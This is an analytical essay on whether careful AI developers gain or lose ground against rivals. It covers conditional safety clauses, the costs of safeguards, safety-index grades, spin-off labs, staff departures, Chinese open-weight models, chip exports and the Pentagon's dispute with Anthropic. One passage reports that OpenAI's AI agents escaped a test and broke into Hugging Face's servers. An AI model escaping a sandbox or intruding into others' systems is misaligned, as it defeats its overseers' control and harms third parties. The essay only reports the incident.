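OpenAI had adopted a clause of this kind in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its work on severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of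 Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Such clauses make a developer behave somewhat like the conditional players in Han and colleagues' race model, who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Two conditional developers can both stay safe indefinitely, but one careless release can make both less safe, even if neither has lost customers.

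OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy differ when a developer does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals begins only when it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If a developer has four careful rivals and an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence about each, it will have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. A duty like Anthropic's would then usually not apply, even though everyone was careful. OpenAI's clause has the opposite weakness, because one careless rival is enough to trigger it. If each of four rivals has an independent 10% chance of a careless release, the chance of at least one such release is 34%.

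Outside audits would help under either rule, since careful developers could use them to prove their care. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it reduces risk much more than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the rival. Cheap safeguards should therefore spread as developers copy each other, but expensive ones probably won't spread without an agreement or a law.

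### What safeguards cost

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can block risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted, because it also includes sessions with dangerous requests.

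An interrupted session also doesn't mean a lost customer. In the earlier example with two developers, being careful lowered a unit's growth factor by 0.2, and careful use spread only if a careful developer kept at least about 56% of the benefit of its reputation. If the filter slowed the growth of careful use by the full 5%, the reduction would be 0.05, and the developer would need to keep only about 14%. The reduction could be larger if the interruptions fall mainly on valuable customers. For example, a drug company might cancel its whole contract if its scientists keep getting answers from the weaker model.

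Filters also use computing power. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described how it could limit this by having a small model scan conversations and call in a stronger one only when something looked suspicious. If the small model added 2% to the computing power needed for an answer and the stronger one added 50%, scanning every conversation with the small model and checking only the most suspicious 5% with the stronger one would add 4.5% overall. With this kind of design, the computing power a safeguard uses depends heavily on how precisely the first filter identifies suspicious conversations.

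Safety work also takes staff time. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that adequate security would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, or 200 to 400 people in a company of 4,000. Some of that work would be worth doing even if the company had no concern for the public, because stolen weights would also help competitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it also moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial". Only twelve weeks had separated Fable 5 from its successor, Fable 5.1.

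These are the costs of particular measures, and nobody outside the company can say how much growth those measures prevented. In February, Anthropic judged that it had introduced its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons at "reasonable costs". Amodei wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Both statements may be true, since they concern different decisions, but each suited the argument the company was making at the time.

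### Selling the strongest model to only a few

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. A public version followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic did this by splitting one model into two products. Fable 5 has the safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is only for approved users, such as certain cybersecurity partners and biologists. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern in September, as did the 5.2 versions in November.

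Calculating the sales that Anthropic gave up in the spring would require knowing how many customers wanted the model, what they would have paid and how many went to a competitor. Comparing revenue before and after the June release would not be enough, partly because government pressure soon forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models temporarily. Some of the sales were probably only postponed. Early customers also paid a relatively high price, since Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5.

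The restriction may have worked as advertising. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes months of headlines about a model most people could not use. Splitting the model into two products lowers the cost of caution further, because approved customers can still buy the abilities Anthropic withholds from everyone else.

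| Measure | Known cost to Anthropic | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Passing risky questions to an older model | Interruptions in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions | Possible victims of attacks, most of whom are not customers |
| Protecting model weights | Roughly 5–10% of staff | Anthropic itself, and the public |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | About two months without general sales | Anyone whose software it could have helped to attack |
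| Delaying the next model | At least six weeks, and over 100 reassigned staff | The public, and rivals that gain time to catch up |

Securing the model weights is the only one of these safety measures that clearly protects the company that pays for it. The others mainly benefit outsiders, so selection between developers would favour them only if customers, investors, recruits or courts rewarded the company for them.

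### Whether safety pays

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delay, less than two weeks after the company went public in a record $81 billion share sale, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. They may have thought that the delay would prevent a costly accident or improve relations with regulators, or that six weeks would not matter. One day's trading cannot show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that investors always penalise restraint.

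Amodei's main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and he calls this a race to the top. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but other companies have copied Anthropic at least once. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

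The race to the top works through imitation, so Anthropic's hiring advantage lasts only until its rivals catch up. The race also works best for practices that rivals can adopt without giving up much. A company might publish a safety policy to win over a few researchers, but it is less likely to delay a product for them.

Business customers pay for some kinds of safety. Anthropic introduced new safeguards for companies along with Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a more intelligent model was no longer enough without tools that address customers' concerns. But companies mostly worry about harm to themselves, such as leaked data or an AI agent that deletes their files. A safeguard for the public can add to those worries. Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days with Fable 5, and Forrester discussed this as a risk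 for businesses that buy the model.

Liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders too, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT will test how far it does. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which removes part of the advantage careless developers had over careful ones. Amodei now wants legislation that would go further by blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. If Congress passed such a law, other American developers would have to accept delays like the one Anthropic imposed on itself.

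### Safety grades and market shares

One could measure how much selection between developers contributed to a change in safety from the same companies' safety grades and market shares at two dates. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts assesses companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to counteract competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable. In terms of the earlier example, the aim is to increase the share of the benefit that a careful developer keeps.

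| Developer | 2024 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ or C | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ or C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C+ or C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D or D− | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D or D− | F (0.47) |

The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes press coverage. The December 2025 grades come from Fortune (2025), and the summer scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

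A full calculation would need numerical scores from both editions, graded to the same standards, and usage or revenue figures for each developer at both dates, counted in the same way. Revenue is a poor measure for Google and Alibaba, which earn most of their money from other things. Use is hard to count for DeepSeek and Mistral, because anyone can download many of their models and run them without reporting it. The calculation would also need figures for each model version to separate retraining from selection inside a developer.

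The grades alone still limit how much selection could have done. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone, the average grade weighted by use could have risen between the 2024 and December 2025 editions because use moved to Anthropic or because the developers' own grades improved. For simplicity, we can assume that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both started *g* points below Anthropic, and that their combined share of use fell from *q* to *q′*.

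- The between-developer part is the share that moved times the gap, or g(q − q′).
- Both companies then rose at least to Anthropic's old grade, so the part inside developers is at least gq′.

Selection between developers can explain more of the improvement than changes inside them only if q − q′ is greater than q′, meaning that OpenAI and Google DeepMind together lost more than half of their share in about a year. This holds whatever numbers one assigns to the letter grades. For example, if the gap was 0.7 points and their share fell from 80% to 70%, selection between developers added 0.07 points and changes inside developers added at least 0.49. If the two companies started at different grades, the same rule applies to their shares weighted by their gaps. Unless the market shifted drastically, most of the improvement came from inside the companies. Part of it may reflect a change in how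 the panel graded or how fully companies answered the survey.

Promises to pause give a clearer result. The reviewers for the summer 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a company scores 1 for its original commitment and less than 1 after weakening or dropping it, all four started at 1. Selection had no differences between them to act on, so the between-developer term is exactly zero and the whole decline is transmission change, whatever happened to their market shares. The original commitments were not identical, so a finer scale might show a small selection term, but the four revisions would still count as transmission change.

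The industry therefore seems to have retreated from these promises out of the fear of rivals that Anthropic described in February, rather than because less careful developers outgrew careful ones. A law or a credible agreement could reduce that fear.

The same episode shows that a company's grade does not establish how safe it is. In February, Anthropic gave up its main promise to pause, yet it still ranked first in July with a C+. The scores combine technical work with governance and openness, and eWeek notes that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

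The summer 2026 scores could be the baseline for a better calculation once the next edition appears. If 10 percentage points of all use moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the average score would rise by 0.10 × (2.66 − 2.28) = 0.038. The same shift from DeepSeek to Anthropic would raise it by 0.219. If every developer's score fell by 0.1, the average would fall by 0.1. The leading companies' scores are so close that even large shifts of customers between them would barely change the average, and modest policy changes could easily outweigh that effect.

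Even complete figures would not show that safety caused a company to grow or shrink. Anthropic came first in all three editions and then completed the largest share sale on record, but customers may have chosen it for its models' abilities, and a rich company can afford more safety staff. With only nine graded companies, one successful product can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. Anthropic's delay could provide more direct evidence if the company and its rivals published how many customers switched while waiting for the new model.

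## AI laboratories founded by people who left over safety

A developer's practices can also spread when people leave to found a new company that works the same way, even if the developer wins no customers. This is group fitness in the MLS2 sense, which counts the new groups that a group founds. Former OpenAI employees co-founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI itself was founded partly in response to Google. In each case, the founders said they would develop AI more safely than existing developers.

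### Why the founders left

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to be built anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, promising to benefit humanity without needing to earn a return. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, came from Google, but neither Altman nor Musk had worked there, so OpenAI is at most partly an offshoot of Google. Control soon mattered to the founders as much as safety. When they discussed a for-profit arm in 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control of the technology. Musk left the board in 2018.

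Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues in 2021. In interviews he has said that the group shared two beliefs. One, a matter of research taste, was that models would keep improving with more computing power. The other, about safety, was that making models larger would not be enough to make them safe. Amodei denies that they left because OpenAI was selling products or had made a deal with Microsoft. He says they disagreed over how to do such things, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Safety and control are hard to separate as motives here, because people who want a company to follow their safety practices need the authority to impose them. Money was probably a minor motive at first, since the founders were leaving a well-funded company for an uncertain one. *AISN #86* (Hiscott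 and Hendrycks, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it went public, but that is weak evidence of what the founders expected in 2020.

Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Sutskever later testified that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Altman returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to make only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. Distrust of Altman was clearly also a motive, and so were Sutskever's views on research, since he has argued that enlarging existing kinds of model will not be enough.

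Musk's xAI fits this category less clearly. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he announced xAI that July. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be safer than OpenAI's because it would find humanity interesting. He had also quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders for years over control and profit.

Safety played a smaller part in the founding of later laboratories. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 without presenting it as a protest. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on leaving in 2025 that he wanted to support safety research, and he now runs a company called River AI. It is unclear whether River AI resulted from a disagreement at xAI.

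### How disagreements produce companies

Employees in other new industries often leave to found competitors. In many of these industries, such spin-offs make up more than a fifth of new companies, according to *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009). Spin-offs also tend to do better than other start-ups. Klepper and Thompson found that many of the leading ones began with a quarrel over strategy. Eight employees left Shockley's laboratory to found Fairchild Semiconductor, which in turn produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel and AMD. A research manager at the laser maker Spectra-Physics had more faith in a miniature laser than the company did, and left to help found Uniphase, whose lasers made hand-held scanners possible.

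Klepper and Thompson's model represents a company's strategy as a number *x* and the best strategy as an unknown target *θ*. The company is worth A − (x − θ)², so large errors reduce its value much more than small ones. Each manager estimates *θ* from experience, and the company follows an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose estimate differs from the company's strategy by Δ expects that strategy to reduce the company's value by Δ², and leaves once Δ² reaches *k*, the cost of starting a company.

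Managers who pooled their evidence and correctly judged its quality would come to agree. To explain why disagreement lasts in their model, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager is better informed than the others and that the others do not realise this.

In an invented example, *x* is the percentage of a developer's staff who work on safety. Four managers think 10% is best and a fifth thinks 30%. If all five have equal influence, the company chooses 14%. This is 16 points below what the fifth manager wants, so Δ² is 256, and if *k* is 200 the manager leaves. If the same manager had 40% of the influence, the company would choose 18%, Δ² would be 144, and the manager would stay.

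The model can explain why spin-offs are more common around the time of a takeover or a change of chief executive, since both can reduce the influence of existing managers. The AI cases fit this pattern loosely. Anthropic's founders left the year after OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft, and Sutskever left six months after failing to remove Altman.

But the managers in this model disagree about what is best for the company. Someone who leaves over safety may agree with the laboratory's managers about what would earn the most, but object because outsiders bear the risk. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that a laboratory founded over safety will outperform its parent. Even for ordinary spin-offs, Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that superior performance is "virtually built into the model" by their assumption that the dissident is right.

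The cost of starting a company also affects which disagreements lead to one. Founders in the car and semiconductor industries could rarely finance their own firms, and a frontier AI laboratory now costs billions of dollars, so investors help to decide which dissidents become founders. Dissidents' beliefs also affect whether they start a laboratory. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said he quit because the company's "culture is broken" (Milmo, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). People who think nobody should be building such systems have little reason to start another laboratory, so founders tend to be people who are worried about AI but eager to build it.

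### What a new laboratory inherits

Successful companies tend to have successful spin-offs. Klepper and Thompson report this pattern for cars, tires, semiconductors, disk drives and law firms, but not for lasers. One of the disk-drive studies found no link between a parent's technology and how long its spin-offs survived. In Klepper and Thompson's model, the same talented person improves first the parent and then the spin-off, so the pattern appears even if employees don't learn good methods at the parent and take them along.

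The sociologist Damon Phillips found more direct evidence that practices pass from parent firms to new ones. Silicon Valley law firms were more likely to promote women if their founders came from firms where women had held leading positions. A similar study of AI developers would compare the testing rules of several parent companies with those of their spin-offs.

When a group splits in Traulsen and Nowak's model, its members divide at random, so each half resembles the whole on average. But people who leave an AI laboratory over safety come mainly from one side of an argument. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees put safety first, and 100 people leave to found a competitor, 90 of them from that group. The new laboratory starts with 90% of its staff putting safety first, while the parent's share falls from 40% to 34%. The total number of such people is unchanged, but they are less evenly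 distributed between the two companies. The between-company part of the variation, *F*, rises from 0 to about 0.12, whereas a random split would have left it close to 0.

The laboratory inherits other traits from the whole company. Anthropic's founders kept OpenAI's confidence in large models and its approach of selling access to them, neither of which had been in dispute. A spin-off may also resemble its parent's past in some respects. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, note that many spin-offs continued old ideas that their parents were abandoning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building highly capable AI first, and to start helping it. People who left because they thought OpenAI was losing that attitude could reasonably see themselves as continuing it.

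Growth can reduce the founders' influence. If the laboratory in the example hires 900 people with the same mix of views as its parent's remaining staff, the share who put safety first falls from 90% to 40%, which was the parent's share before the founders left. To stay different from its parent, the laboratory has to recruit people who share its founders' concern, persuade the others, or keep the founders in charge.

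### Whether careful developers have more offspring

Selection favours careful developers in the MLS2 sense only if they give rise to more laboratories than careless developers do, or longer-lived ones, and those laboratories are also careful. There is too little evidence to establish either condition.

Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and Thinking Machines all have founders from OpenAI. Testing whether more careful labs have more careful offspring requires several parent labs. With one parent, it is only possible to observe how much the offspring vary, which is a great deal. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored somewhat above OpenAI, and xAI scored far below it. Former DeepMind employees helped found Inflection and Mistral, but mainly for reasons other than safety, and Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft after about two years.

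Former OpenAI staff have founded many laboratories, but OpenAI's safety practices may not have contributed to this. OpenAI was large and famous, its former staff could raise money easily, and its leaders fought repeatedly over control, all of which could also explain this. Anthropic has the best safety grade but does not appear to have produced a laboratory of comparable size.

Klepper and Thompson's model suggests that careful developers could have fewer spin-offs of this kind, because safety staff have less reason to leave a company that gives them enough influence. Suppose one developer scores 0.8 for carefulness and keeps its staff, while another scores 0.4 and splits into a parent at 0.3 and a spin-off at 0.9. Counting each company equally, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.67. In the Price equation, the selection term is −0.10 because the less careful developer left more descendants.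 The transmission term is +0.20 because those descendants are on average more careful than the company they came from. Dividing the sum of the two terms, 0.10, by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives the rise of 0.07.

The founding of Anthropic was reproduction in a loose sense, since OpenAI gave rise to another company that kept some of its traits. It is poor evidence that selection favours careful companies. If Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI, that was mostly because its founders set out to change what they had inherited.

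### People who leave and people who move

Employees who change companies can make developers more alike or less alike, depending on who moves. Suppose two developers each employ 1,000 people, and 60% of the staff put safety first at one and 30% at the other. If 100 people chosen at random move in each direction, the shares become 57% and 33%. But if 100 people who put safety first move from the second developer to the first, and 100 people with other priorities move from the first to the second, the shares become 70% and 20%.

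SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. The estimates do not include people's reasons for moving, and a fast-growing company with valuable shares would attract engineers even if none of them cared about safety. Some of the best-known moves did involve safety. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but left for Thinking Machines about six months later.

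In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports the two sides' conflicting accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

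OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the three did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate. The effect on the company could be similar either way. It has lost three people who worked on safety, and they fear that communications about their dismissal have discouraged others from disagreeing openly. Under the model, further departures would become more likely if the remaining safety staff lost influence. Balesni had also been working across companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and such work can spread a safety practice without anyone changing employers. None of the three appears to have founded an organisation by early December.

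### Whether a safer competitor helps

In the earlier example of five managers, the company put 14% of its staff on safety while the dissident stayed. After the dissident leaves, the remaining managers choose 10%, and the new laboratory chooses 30%. The average, weighted by each company's share of AI use, rises only if the new laboratory has more than 20% of use, which was the dissident's share of influence in the old company. The same rule holds for any numbers, as long as the new laboratory follows the dissident's view and competition changes neither company's policy.

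But competition probably does change their policies. Suppose the new laboratory wins 30% of use, so the average rises to 16%. If the race then makes both companies cut their safety staff by 3 percentage points, the average falls to 13%, which is lower than if nobody had left. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team also usually raises the risk of disaster.

Amodei expects competition to work in the opposite direction. In an October 2026 exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, questioned whether Anthropic still behaved like a safety company. Amodei defended his idea of a race to the top, saying it works much better if the careful company is at the frontier. He listed costly decisions such as supporting a California safety law, filtering dangerous biological requests, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell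 to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to, among other things, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and the February policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly.

The two lists are compatible, because staying at the frontier is part of Amodei's strategy. The disagreement is over whether Anthropic influences its competitors more than it speeds them up, and there is evidence of both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies soon after Anthropic did. Anthropic also held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid starting a race, but according to Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*, rumours that it was developing a chatbot still helped push OpenAI to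 release ChatGPT that November.

Anthropic still differs from its competitors. In July 2026 it was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). But this is weak evidence of a lasting safety culture, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free downloadable ones.

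The strongest public criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included safety researchers and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, people who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a mixed group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

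Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson's claim could be true even if the statement is right, because the spokesperson was comparing Anthropic with other developers, while the signatories object to what all of them are doing and single out Anthropic for its claim to be different. Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index is consistent with both views.

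The charge of safety branding also matters for selection between developers. If recruits and customers reward a reputation for safety without being able to check it, a company can keep the reputation after weakening the practices that earned it. The founding story may help, because people know why the founders left OpenAI and may assume the company still works as the founders intended.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, considers the argument that a careful company should join a race it cannot stop. He is not sure what is right in that position, but he argues that anyone who builds such dangerous technology has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic's work on legislation matters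 more than how its safeguards compare with OpenAI's, but its record on legislation is also mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. However, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing.

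## When a company's success harms its country, or a country's success harms the world

Laws can reward careful AI companies, but governments also want cheap technology, military strength and an advantage over other countries. Some companies profit in ways that officials think weaken the country, and at least one has lost government business because of a precaution. A country can also get ahead of others in ways that leave everyone less safe.

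### American companies that use Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own servers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report calling American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

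US lawmakers had studied three companies, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

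The companies have a good case for using Chinese models. In a July letter, included in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that these models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation, and that American developers don't yet offer an open-weight alternative that matches this combination. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, and running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer later changes the terms for new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking by any of the three companies in the parts of the report it reviewed.

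The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products, as Anysphere did. They also expect the terms for using the models to get worse. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

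Whether this is a conflict between company and country depends on costs that nobody can observe yet. Suppose 100 companies each save $1 million by using a Chinese model, and each one's decision adds $1.5 million to the expected cost of being forced to replace the model later, which all 100 share through taxes. Each company pays only $15,000 of the cost its own decision adds, so they all adopt the model, and each ends up $500,000 worse off. But if each decision added only $500,000 to the shared cost, every company would end up $500,000 better off, and the country would benefit too.

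Companies are already saving money, but the harm to the country is still mostly a fear. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its others almost immediately. By this account, DoorDash is much less dependent than the rural carriers were, although companies have reason to play down their dependence.

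The chairmen do cite harm that has already happened. In September and October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But attackers can download such a model whether or not DoorDash uses one, so keeping American companies away from Chinese models would not have prevented the attack.

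Chinese developers may be losing money for their country's benefit. According to the chairmen, the leading ones are making heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing to keep operating. If so, giving models away slows a developer's growth but increases its country's influence, and the subsidies offset part of the developer's loss. However, companies in many countries give products away to win users, so losses alone don't prove that these developers are serving a national strategy.

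IANS reports that the chairmen want to bar contractors from using Chinese models in their work for the federal government, and operators of critical infrastructure from using them where the risk is high. They also want an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. Restrictions would make companies give up some of their savings for the country's sake, but a good American alternative could remove the conflict. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

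### Chip sales to China

American chip makers sell to China, but the US government has restricted exports of the best AI chips because it worries that they will strengthen Chinese developers and the Chinese military. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip from its older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

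*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company would ship no more of them and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia is now selling less than its licences allow, so the company and US export policy no longer conflict over these chips.

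The Chinese Hopper sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Leaving out the Hopper sales, that would be growth of about 15% in three months. These figures don't show how much Nvidia could have sold in China without any restrictions, which might be far more.

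Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until this autumn, argued for years that export controls help Chinese chip makers by giving them a protected market, and that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on American chips and software. This reverses the Huawei argument, because China is now the country at risk of dependence. Huang's argument is plausible in the long run, but selling the chips also gives Chinese developers more computing power immediately.

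A sale can benefit both countries and still shrink one country's lead. Suppose American developers have 80 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 20. If Nvidia sells ten more units to China, no American developer loses anything and Nvidia earns money, but the American share of the total falls from 80% to 73%. Whether someone approves of the sale will probably depend on whether they care more about American wealth or America's lead.

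The government's 25% gives it a share of the gain without reducing the security risk. If the 25% applied to all $2.4 billion, the government would have received $600 million. The charge would discourage harmful sales only if it were higher for more dangerous customers.

The feared harm from these particular sales has not been shown. The House committees found that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek's technology, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. These findings show that the Chinese military wants Chinese AI, but not that licensed Nvidia chips trained or ran it.

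### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

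The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he might designate the company a supply-chain risk, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

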